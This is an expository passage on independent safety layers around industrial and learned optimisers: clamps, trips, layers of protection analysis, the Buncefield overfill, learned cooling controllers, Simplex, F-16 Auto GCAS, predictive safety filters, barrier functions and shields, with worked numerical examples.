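An industrial optimiser usually sends *set-points*, which are target values such as a feed rate of 5, to the *basic control system* rather than moving valves itself. The basic control system is a collection of simple feedback controllers that adjust the valves until the measured flow matches the target. It also sounds alarms for the operators.

A *clamp* is a fixed range for a set-point. If the optimiser outputs a feed set-point of 5 and the clamp's upper limit is 4, the basic control system receives 4. The clamp only compares two numbers, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and no error in the optimiser's model or objective can affect it.

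A *safety instrumented system* has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, separate from the basic control system. When a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, the logic unit triggers a *trip*, which brings the plant to a safe state, for instance by closing the feed. IEC 61511, an international standard first published in 2003, covers the design, testing and upkeep of such systems in process plants, from first concept to decommissioning. It requires them to be independent because a stuck valve or a misreading gauge in the basic control system may have caused the emergency, and a trip that used the same valve or gauge would fail too. Many plants add purely mechanical protection, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure.

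A trip set at 11 bar closes the feed valve when its gauge reads that pressure, whether the optimiser had the wrong gain, an operator typed the wrong number or a cooling pump failed. The designers need to know how fast the pressure can rise in the worst case, with the feed wide open, and how long the shutdown takes, but they don't need to predict what the optimiser will do. A much more capable optimiser wouldn't change either figure if it acted through the same pumps and valves.

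### The reactor with a clamp and a trip

With the clamp at $u=4$, the pressure settles at no more than four times the gain, so it stays within the 10 bar operating limit only while the gain is at most 2.5. The real gain is 2.6, so the vessel reaches 10.4 bar. Like constraint tightening, the clamp depends on an assumption about the highest possible gain and reduces production when that assumption is too cautious. But the clamp still limits $u$ if the optimiser's software has a bug, or if the product's price triples and outweighs a penalty.

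The trip protects the vessel, which is rated for 12 bar. Suppose the pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar a second and the valve closes within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 11 bar. The pressure then peaks at 11.8 bar or less. In general the designer needs

$$p_{\text{trip}} + r\,\tau + e \;\le\; p_{\max},$$

where $r$ is the fastest possible rise, $\tau$ is the time from crossing the trip point to a closed valve (including delays in the sensor and the logic), and $e$ is the most by which the gauge may read low. Here 0.2 bar remains for $e$. If the gauge reads 0.3 bar low, or the valve takes 3 seconds, the pressure can exceed 12 bar.

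The trip does not enforce the operating limit, and it stops production when it acts. The optimiser's chosen feed of 5 would set off the trip at any gain above 2.2, but the clamp raises that threshold to 2.75. At gains between 2.5 and 2.75, the clamped reactor would still run above its operating limit without tripping, so the engineers might add an *override* to the basic control system. This controller cuts the feed whenever the measured pressure exceeds 10 bar. At the real gain, it would settle on a feed of about 3.85.

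| Layer | What it does in the reactor | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Keeps the feed set-point at 4 or below | The gain is at most 2.5, and the real flow matches the set-point |
| Override in the basic control system | Brings the measured pressure back to 10 bar | The gauge is right, the valve moves, and the pressure rises slowly enough for feedback |
| Trip | Shuts off the feed at 11 bar | The rise is at most 0.4 bar a second, the valve closes within 2 seconds, the gauge reads at most 0.2 bar low, and the pressure stops rising once the feed stops |

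Whether the last assumption in the table holds depends on the chemistry. If the reaction gives off heat, the material already in the vessel can keep raising the pressure after the feed has stopped. Closing the feed valve would then not be enough, so the trip would also have to open a vent or flood the vessel with coolant.

### How often a layer fails

A trip is idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed for months. Engineers describe its reliability by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not act when the plant needs it. Suppose a trip has a 2% chance of developing a hidden fault in any year, and staff test it once a year. A fault appears on average halfway between two tests, so the trip is out of order about 1% of the time, and its probability of failure on demand is about 0.01. Testing twice as often halves this probability.

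*Safety integrity levels* divide this scale into tenfold steps. A level 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a level 2 function between once in 100 and once in 1,000. Level 4, the highest, covers failures between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

Most large plants use *layers of protection analysis* to decide which level a trip needs. For each pair of cause and consequence, the analyst estimates how often the cause arises and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent layer fails. Suppose a wrong gain leads the optimiser to overfeed the reactor once a year, the operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a trip, the vessel would exceed its rating about once in 1,000 years. If the company tolerates this once in 200,000 years, the trip must reduce the frequency by a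 factor of 200, so it may fail on at most 0.5% of demands, which is level 2.

This calculation starts from how often the cause occurs, which an optimiser can change. An optimiser that keeps returning to an active constraint might overfeed the reactor every week instead of every year. The expected number of accidents would then rise as much as 52-fold with the same equipment, though by less if staff repair a fault the first time it shows. For protection that the plant needs frequently or continuously, the standards specify dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand.

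### Two layers with a common cause of failure

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000. But some events disable both, such as a power cut, a faulty batch of gauges or a technician who miscalibrates two instruments in the same way. If 5% of each layer's failures have such a common cause, the probability that both fail is

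$$0.05\times 0.01 + (0.95\times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059,$$

or about 6 in 10,000, six times the independent figure.

Most of the total now comes from the common cause, so adding a third layer exposed to the same cause lowers the total only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. Engineers can reduce it more by varying the type of sensor, the manufacturer or the maintenance crew between layers. The 5% is hard to establish because joint failures are rare, and a single plant may never record one.

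### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, after its gauge and its independent shutdown switch both failed. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) summarises the official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency.

A pipeline delivery into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, had begun the evening before. At 03:05 the tank's level gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The supervisors relied on alarms to control the filling, but all three of the tank's level alarms took their reading from that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch higher up should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it didn't work either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. It formed a vapour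 cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 06:00, probably because of a spark from the firewater pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch had failed because a padlock was missing. Staff tested the switch by raising a lever, which simulated a full tank, and then returning the lever to horizontal. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working, because the same design could also serve as a low-level detector. The padlock was meant to hold the lever at horizontal. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installation contractor, whose staff seem to have thought that the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off. A periodic test normally lowers the probability of failure on demand, but this one could leave the switch disabled until the next test.

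The gauge and the switch had separate sensors and failed for unrelated physical reasons, but one contractor had supplied the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers were responsible for both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week, and nobody had properly identified the cause. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, and that the switch, which was often inoperable, made the site more dependent on the gauge. Management never examined the two together. An estimate that each device would fail one time in 100, and therefore that both would fail together one time in 10,000, would have been wrong about each device's failure rate and about their independence.

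Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline also rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A faster flow makes the level rise faster, so a gap between the trip point and the limit that was once sufficient may no longer be enough.

A simple prediction could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank between 03:05 and 05:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the displayed level did not change. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm on such a mismatch. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed version already had a related function, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. Models can therefore help a protection system, as long as a disagreement between model and gauge raises an alarm and the model cannot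 override the trip.

After the Buncefield fire, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a padlock. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks. A joint group of industry and regulators then proposed layers of protection analysis as a consistent way to set these systems' integrity levels, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

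### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres provide a well-known example of such layers around a learned optimiser. In 2016 Google reported that recommendations from a neural network had cut its cooling energy by up to 40%, with staff carrying them out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it ran through the following steps:

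1. The local system sends readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict energy use and temperatures for different combinations of actions.
3. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and drops those with low confidence.
4. It looks for the lowest predicted energy use and checks the chosen actions against a list of safety constraints that the data-centre operators have written.
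5. The local control system checks the actions again, against its own constraints, before applying them.

Monitoring continues after an action has gone through. If the system violates a safety constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state, with the site's conventional rules as a backup. Operators can also switch to those rules at any time.

The confidence estimate in step 3 comes from the learned system, so it can be wrong along with the predictions. The local check in step 5 is outside that system and works much like a clamp on set-points. The monitoring reacts to what has happened, as a trip does, but a data centre cannot respond by shutting everything off, because its servers need constant cooling. Its safe state is therefore another working controller, which somebody has to keep ready.

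In 2018, Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30% relative to the sites' historical performance, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. They had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting that this would reduce the savings. The figures come from a company blog post, which doesn't include how often each layer stopped an action. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics had already faulted the 2016 claim of 40% savings for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

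### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar system in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Working with the building-controls company Trane, they ran it for three months at each of two sites, alternating daily with Trane's rule-based controller. Adjusted for weather and cooling load, the energy savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

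The system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature. It could guarantee the action constraints by discarding any action that broke one, but it had to rely on predictions for the measured quantities. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to choose penalty weights for soft constraints and impossible to guarantee hard constraints on future measurements, so they settled for a filter that works if the predictions are correct.

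At each step the filter tested up to 100,000 candidate actions with ten neural networks. It kept an action only if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. Even if that standard deviation matched the true error and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. The standard deviation can also understate the error, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake and agree closely on a wrong prediction. One fault they could share appeared in early versions of the model, which largely ignored the actions because the old controller had rarely varied them and the model could predict well without them.

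The building's own control system ran safety checks outside the learned system and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if a violation exceeded a tolerable amount or if no candidate action satisfied the constraints. The reactor's optimiser had no such fallback when its problem became infeasible at 10.8 bar. During the trials, the learned system met its measured constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some of both controllers' violations occurred because the team had set the limits too tight.

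A measured limit depends on the accuracy of its sensor, as one behaviour that Luo and colleagues count as an improvement shows. The shared water supply had an upper limit of 45°F. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe, and the system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of exactly 45°F on the shared pipe, where the limit applied. This was correct if the chiller's sensor was at fault. If the pipe's sensor had been reading low instead, the water would have been too warm even though every constraint appeared to be satisfied. Other sensors at the sites drifted, jumped or stuck at one value.

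### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers now run in some working data centres, but public evidence about them is limited. There seems to be no public account of whether Google's 2018 system still operates in its original form. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. One of the better results, published in 2025 and cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, is a saving of 14–21% in a production data centre.

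*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. It mentions one comparison between limits inside and outside the optimiser. Correcting a controller's actions after it chose them, combined with imitation training, led to far fewer temperature violations than putting penalties in its reward. The imitation training may account for part of that difference.

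Some recent projects only advise staff, and others would control the cooling but are still at the trial stage. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the data-centre company Aligned was installing software from Phaidra, which develops AI for data-centre operations, as a read-only layer that detects faults and advises staff. *UAE Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure, Khazna, and Agility announce pilot* (Zawya) describes a planned trial of Phaidra's cooling agents in the United Arab Emirates. *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* (Telecompaper) describes a proof of concept in which a system would predict server temperatures and adjust the cooling.

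Liquid coolant at the cloud company CoreWeave warms slowly, so a conventional controller responds to a jump in computing load three to five minutes late, and operators overcool the machines to leave a margin. Phaidra (2026) announced in March that the agent it supplies to CoreWeave instead reads the power drawn by the racks and sends new set-points to the cooling units before the coolant measurably warms. Phaidra claims that this reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller, and that the two companies are extending the agents throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

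Phaidra also proposes using the steadier temperatures to run the coolant warmer. This would save energy but use up some of the margin that overcooling had provided, leaving less time to react to a wrong prediction. The processors protect themselves by slowing down when they get too hot, whatever set-point the agent has sent. As long as that works, a bad prediction should slow computing but not damage the hardware.

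## Filters that replace unsafe actions before they are applied

The trip on the reactor stops production when the pressure reaches 11 bar. A *safety filter* acts earlier and usually more gently. It checks each action the optimiser proposes before the action reaches the plant, and passes it on if a safe continuation exists. Otherwise it substitutes another action, often only slightly different. This lets an untrusted optimiser run the plant most of the time, but someone has to work out which continuations are safe, and that takes more knowledge of the plant than a trip requires.

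### The Simplex architecture

An early version of the idea came from the problem of upgrading software. Operators of industrial and military systems often kept outdated control programs because they could not risk a fault in the replacement. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which explains how to run an untrusted program safely. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes his Simplex architecture as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. In the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, the architecture has three parts:

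- a complex controller that performs better but is less reliable
- a simple controller that performs worse but is highly reliable
- a safety check, with the logic that switches to the simple controller.

In a simple example, a fast new program sorts a list, and a short test checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the test fails, bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct, sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the new program does, so nobody has to verify it.

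A plant is harder to protect because it can't undo a bad action the way a computer can discard a bad list. The switch to the simple controller has to happen while that controller can still recover. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 m to stop. At 30 m from the wall, the car has not yet broken its limit, which is to avoid hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

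The check must therefore compare the car's state with a *safe set*, a set of states that satisfy the limits and from which some available control keeps the system in the set. Here it contains every combination of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/10$. The check must also allow for how far the car could move and how much it could speed up before the check runs again. If the check runs every 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² could travel another 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s in that time. It would then need 41.2 m to stop, so at 20 m/s the switch to the brakes must happen at any distance below 43.2 m. This threshold depends on the brakes, the engine and the sensors, but not on the complex controller's objective.

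*Runtime assurance* is a design in which a monitor checks an unverified controller while it runs, and a verified controller can take over. A plant trip works the same way, with closing a valve as the simple fallback.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out under high acceleration, lost their orientation or concentrated too hard on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent this. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position, and starts a recovery at the last instant. An earlier pull-up would interfere with low-level missions, where pilots have to fly close to the ground.

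The pilot is the complex controller here, and the pull-up is the simple one. The system only has to determine where the hillside is and whether the aircraft can still clear it, not why the pilot is flying towards it.

Testing ended in the autumn of 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative and independent, the chance of failure per pull-up is probably below about one in 560, which would correspond to safety integrity level 2. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. AFRL also states that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work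 on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on F-16 components for it in March 2026.

The count of saves can't give a failure rate without the number of times an aircraft needed the system and it did not act. Still, the saves are probably the best evidence from fielded systems that a filter can override a highly capable controller without a model of how the controller works. Air Force Reserve Command describes a 2001 crash that killed a test pilot and a photographer in a jet without the system. The commander of the pilot's squadron later said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

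The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog, so it protects against a pilot's mistakes but not against a pilot who intends to hit the ground. A filter on an untrusted optimiser would have to prevent the optimiser from using any such override.

### The predictive safety filter

In Simplex, a proposal that is slightly too fast can trigger full braking. The safe set is also hard to compute for anything more complicated than a car on a straight road. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) notes that the usual methods either produce an overcautious set or work only for systems with up to three or four state variables.

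The *predictive safety filter* avoids most of this calculation. The designer supplies a small safe set, such as the states near a standstill, and the filter checks at every step whether the plant could still get there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the check as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \; \|v_0 - u_{\text{prop}}\|$$

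$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat{x}, \qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,v_i), \qquad x_i\in X_i, \qquad v_i\in U_i, \qquad x_N\in S_N.$$

Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the optimiser's proposed action. The sets $X_i$ and $U_i$ are the limits on states and actions, which tighten at later steps, and $S_N$ is the tightened safe set. The problem resembles model predictive control, but it minimises only the distance between the first action and the proposal. The rest of the plan is a backup that the plant does not normally carry out in full.

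At every time step the filter does the following:

1. It measures the state and receives the proposed action.
2. It solves the problem with the full horizon $N$. If a solution exists, it applies $v_0$, which equals the proposal whenever the proposal is safe.
3. If there is no solution, it solves the problem again with a shorter horizon, just long enough to finish the last backup plan, and applies the first action. This amounts to following the old plan, with corrections for whatever has happened since.
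4. If the horizon has shrunk to zero, the plant has reached the safe set, and the filter switches to a simple controller that works there.

A further constraint keeps the backup plan in regions where the estimated model error is within an allowed bound. A learning controller can then explore the edges of the region the model describes well, but the filter stops it from going far beyond them.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°). The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, which left 5° for overshoot. The safe set contained states within 30° of hanging and slower than 30° a second, where the motor could switch off. The filter therefore allowed a swing towards the top only if the pendulum could return to this set within 20 steps without breaking a limit. The filter's model started with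 little data, all from near the hanging position. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of simulated time, the pendulum reached the top without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

### Why a feasible start is enough

Like tube-based control, the filter relies on recursive feasibility, and the argument for it is short. Suppose first that the model is exact and that the simple controller keeps the plant inside the safe set once it is there. At time $k$ the filter finds a plan $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_{N-1}$ that ends in the safe set, and applies $v_0$. At time $k+1$ it could use

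$$v_1,\; v_2,\; \dots,\; v_{N-1},\; v_{\text{safe}},$$

where $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the simple controller's action at the end of the old plan. The old plan already kept the limits up to its last state, and $v_{\text{safe}}$ keeps the plant in the safe set for one step more. The problem at $k+1$ therefore has at least one solution. The filter may find another that is closer to the new proposal, but it can't be left without any. By induction, a feasible plan at the start implies a feasible plan at every later step, and hence that the limits hold at every step.

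Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter places a weaker requirement on the safe set. Once the plant is in the set, the set's controller must keep it within the limits, but the plant may leave the set, as a pendulum swinging from 30° might. The full-horizon problem can then become infeasible, but the rest of the last plan still solves the problem with a shorter horizon.

With an imperfect model, the tightened limits leave room for correction. In the earlier tube example (an error of up to 0.2 bar per step, with feedback halving any gap), the plan must stay 0.2 bar below the limit one step ahead, 0.3 bar two steps ahead and 0.35 bar three steps ahead. If the first step misses by the full 0.2 bar, feedback halves that error to 0.1 bar by the next step. That next point was two steps ahead and is now one step ahead, so its required margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2 bar, which frees the 0.1 bar needed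 to absorb the remaining error. The same holds for every later point, so the rest of the old plan, once corrected, is still feasible.

This argument doesn't depend on the optimiser's objective. The proposed action affects only which of several safe plans the filter chooses, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained policy, a random one, or the student driver Wabersich and Zeilinger mention as a possible user. A more capable optimiser doesn't weaken the proof, but it may take the plant to unfamiliar states where the error bound is wrong. The constraint on model error is meant to prevent this, and in the pendulum simulation it relied on the learned model's uncertainty estimates. Filters built on learned world models depend on such estimates even more.

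The 2018 theorem also gives no number for the permitted model error. It states only that, for any chosen margin, a sufficiently small error is harmless with a probability that the designer specifies. To find a number, the paper proposes sampling possible plants from the model's probability distribution, simulating the filter on each, and reducing the permitted error until every simulation stays within the limits. A real plant unlike any of the samples could still violate the limits.

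The margins can become large. In the pendulum simulation, they reduced the limits by 2% one step ahead and, according to the paper's formula, by about 38% twenty steps ahead. A longer horizon gives the plant more time to reach the safe set but tightens the limits at the end of the plan.

### When the filter finds no backup plan

An unmodelled disturbance can leave the filter without a feasible plan, just as the reactor's optimiser had none at 10.8 bar. The rest of the last backup plan may not help, because it assumes the plant reached the state the model predicted.

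Softening the limits lets the filter return an action even when no plan satisfies all of them. The filter first calculates the smallest violations that any plan could achieve from the present state. Among plans with no larger violations, it then finds the action closest to the proposed one. If a fully safe plan exists, the result is the same as with hard limits. But Wabersich and Zeilinger point out in their 2021 paper that this simple version may not bring the plant back to a state with a safe plan. The filter could keep choosing the least bad action while the plant stays outside its limits.

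Wabersich and Zeilinger's remedy is to calculate the violations against limits that tighten progressively along the plan, and to heavily penalise ending outside the safe set. The total penalty then falls at each step while the plant is outside the recoverable region, so the plant converges back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this in simulation on a small linear system and a vehicle. The proof assumes that the disturbance has passed and the model is accurate again. It also covers only states from which the available actions can bring the plant back, which excludes a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

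### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* allows a filter to work without planning ahead. The designer finds a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then requires that $h$ fall no faster than $a$ times its current value:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -a\,h(x), \qquad a>0.$$

Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as $h$ does. Therefore $h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-at}$, so $h$ never becomes negative if it starts positive.

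For many machines the rate of change is linear in the action, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $f$ now the plant's drift and $g$ the effect of the action. The filter then solves

$$\min_u \; \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -a\,h(x).$$

This is a *quadratic programme*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solvers handle small ones very quickly. The solution changes the proposed action as little as the condition allows.

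For example, if the action $u$ directly sets how fast a quantity $x$ rises, and the limit on $x$ is 10, then $h = 10 - x$ and the condition becomes $u \le a(10-x)$. With $a=1$ and $x=8$, the filter passes a proposed rate of 1.5 per second and reduces a proposed rate of 5 to 2. At $x = 9.5$ it allows a rate of at most 0.5, and at the limit it allows no increase.

Now suppose that $x$ also rises by 0.3 a second for a reason the model leaves out. An optimiser that always asks for more will get the maximum, so the real rate is $a(10-x) + 0.3$. The quantity stops rising when this equals zero:

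$$x = 10 + \frac{0.3}{a}.$$

The value of $x$ settles at 10.3 for $a=1$ and at 10.1 for $a=3$. It exceeds the limit by a small and predictable amount because the filter uses a fresh measurement at every moment, so the error does not accumulate. If the designers know that the unmodelled rise is at most 0.3, they can subtract 0.3 from the permitted rate, and $x$ then settles no higher than 10. With no disturbance, it settles at 9.7 for $a=1$ and at 9.9 for $a=3$.

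A very large $a$ may not make the violation negligible, because it lets the plant approach the limit faster. With $a=3$, the permitted rate at $x=8$ is 6 a second. If the filter updates only every half second, $x$ can reach 11 before the next check, past the limit of 10, even with a perfect model. To prevent this in the example, $a$ times the update interval must not exceed one. A machine with inertia also needs stronger brakes for a larger $a$.

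Finding $h$ is the difficult part. For the car, the distance to the wall is unsuitable because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The function $h = d - v^2/10$ works because full braking keeps it constant. For more complicated systems, *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) lists methods for finding $h$ that need a stabilising controller in advance, apply only to particular kinds of system, or become impractical as the system grows.

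The same paper treats the barrier filter as a predictive filter with a horizon of one step, and lengthens the horizon. A cautious barrier function, which is easier to find, then has to hold only at the end of the plan, so the plant can move more freely before then. The method allows for bounded disturbances by requiring the predicted states to lie far enough inside the limits. These margins grow with the horizon, and if they become too large, no state satisfies them. To save computing time, the filter solves its optimisation problem only when the proposed action would fail the check.

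### Shields for discrete systems

A computer can find the safe set exactly for systems with a finite number of states, such as a robot on a grid or a set of traffic lights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm marks the states that break the rule, then marks every state from which each available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. A *shield* then permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. It can give the learner a list of these actions, or check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. Suppose a pump must run for at least three seconds once it starts,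 and adds up to 2 litres a second to a 100-litre tank. The shield forbids starting the pump above 94 litres, because it could add 6 litres before it can be stopped. The guarantee covers every response in the simplified model, but if the real pump can add 3 litres a second, the tank may overflow.

### What every guarantee assumes

These filters use different mathematics but need much the same information about the plant. The car example shows what can happen when one assumption is wrong. In each row of the table below, the car passes the check at 20 m/s with the wall apparently just far enough away, accelerates until the filter intervenes, and then brakes. In the row without a usable safe set, it starts braking only when it reaches the wall.

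| What the guarantee needs | How it might fail | Speed at which the car hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on model error | The model leaves out a downhill slope, so full braking slows the car by only 4 m/s² | 9 m/s |
| A trustworthy state estimate | The distance sensor reads 3 m too far | 5.5 m/s |
| A known safe set | The designers check only that the car is not touching the wall | At least 20 m/s |
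| Enough actuator authority | The brakes overheat and slow the car by only 2 m/s² | 16 m/s |
| Enough time | The filter takes 0.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.1 | 12 m/s |

Engineers who do not know the bound on model error can try to learn it. In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) estimate a linear plant's model while the filter runs, and tighten the limits according to how uncertain the estimate still is. The margin for model error shrinks as data arrive, provided the data keep covering all the directions in which the plant's state and inputs can vary. A filter that holds the plant steady near a limit may produce little data of this kind. The margin for random noise remains. In the basic version, with two state variables and a 1% permitted chance of failure, it is about 20 times the largest noise standard deviation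 the designers assume. A later version in the paper reduces this margin by estimating the noise as well. The method also needs some prior knowledge, including upper bounds on the noise and on the size of the model's parameters.

Farokhi and colleagues guarantee that the next state is safe with a chosen probability, if the filter's optimisation problem has a solution. With a 0.1% chance of failure at each step and independent failures, a plant would get through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 guarantee is stronger because its probability covers all future steps together, but it needs an error bound that holds at every step.

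The state estimate matters as much as the model. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig note in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* that a filter that ignores estimation errors generally cannot guarantee safety. Their filter calculates an upper bound on the estimation error at each step and adds it to the margins. They simulated a mass on a spring that started at position 0.79, with a limit of 0.85. The sensor measured only the position, with a small error. Without the filter, the proposed inputs broke the limit immediately, but with it the mass stayed within its limits for all 60 steps. The bound on the estimation error depends on a bound on the sensor's error, so a stuck gauge, like the one at Buncefield, would still defeat the filter.

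### A model car on a real track

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested a predictive safety filter on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car, using a track 0.80 m wide and a motion-capture system to locate the car. The filter ran on a laptop and solved its optimisation problem 80 times a second over a horizon of 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds. Its safe set contained states near the centre of the track from which a simple controller could follow the centre line.

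In one test, a person drove the car with a joystick. The filter left the commands almost unchanged while the driving was safe. When the driver deliberately failed to turn into corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter changed the steering and throttle to keep the car on the track. In another test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert racing controller. During the first round of training, the network's commands would have cut corners, and the filter intervened several times. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major corrections.

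The experiment did not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Tearle and colleagues treated the track edges and the safe set as soft constraints so that the filter would always find a solution. They verified the safe set for bends of constant curvature by running 1,000 searches for a counterexample from random starting points. The guarantee does not strictly hold where one bend meets the next, although the car handled these transitions in practice. The test shows that the filter can work at the physical limits of a fast machine, but it does not show that the filter will never fail. The car also relied on a motion-capture system, which gives better state estimates than most vehicles have.

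### Adding stability

A filter that enforces only the limits allows the plant to swing between them indefinitely. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MPC as a Copilot*, propose a filter that also brings the plant to a chosen steady state. Adding a stability condition to a barrier filter is difficult because the barrier may forbid the action that moves the plant towards its target, and the quadratic programme then has no solution. Designers can soften the stability condition, but they then lose the guarantee of stability.

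Yan and colleagues solve two problems at each step. An ordinary predictive controller first finds its own plan, which keeps the limits and leads to the target. The filter then looks for the action nearest to the external proposal, subject to three conditions. The new plan must keep the limits, it must rejoin the controller's plan after $M$ steps, and it may cost only slightly more on the way. The permitted extra cost is $\alpha$ times the cost $\ell$ of the current step. If $V$ is the predictive controller's optimal cost, it follows that

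$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,u).$$

For any $\alpha$ below one, $V$ falls at every step until the plant reaches the target, whatever the external controller proposes. With $\alpha = 0$, the filter normally allows only the predictive controller's own action. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $M$ give the external controller more freedom. Designers can also change $\alpha$ during operation. They might set it above one while a robot explores, so that the filter enforces only the limits, and below one when the robot has to return.

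The external controller can then delay the plant's arrival at the target but not prevent it. This suits a robot that must return to its base, though perhaps not an optimiser meant to find a better operating point than the one its designers chose. Yan and colleagues also assume an exact model, and all three of their case studies are simulations. In one, part of the proposed command would make a state variable grow by 10% at every step, but the filter still brings the system to rest. With an inexact model, the filter would need margins for the cost comparison as well as for the limits.

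## Checks that rely on a learned model themselves

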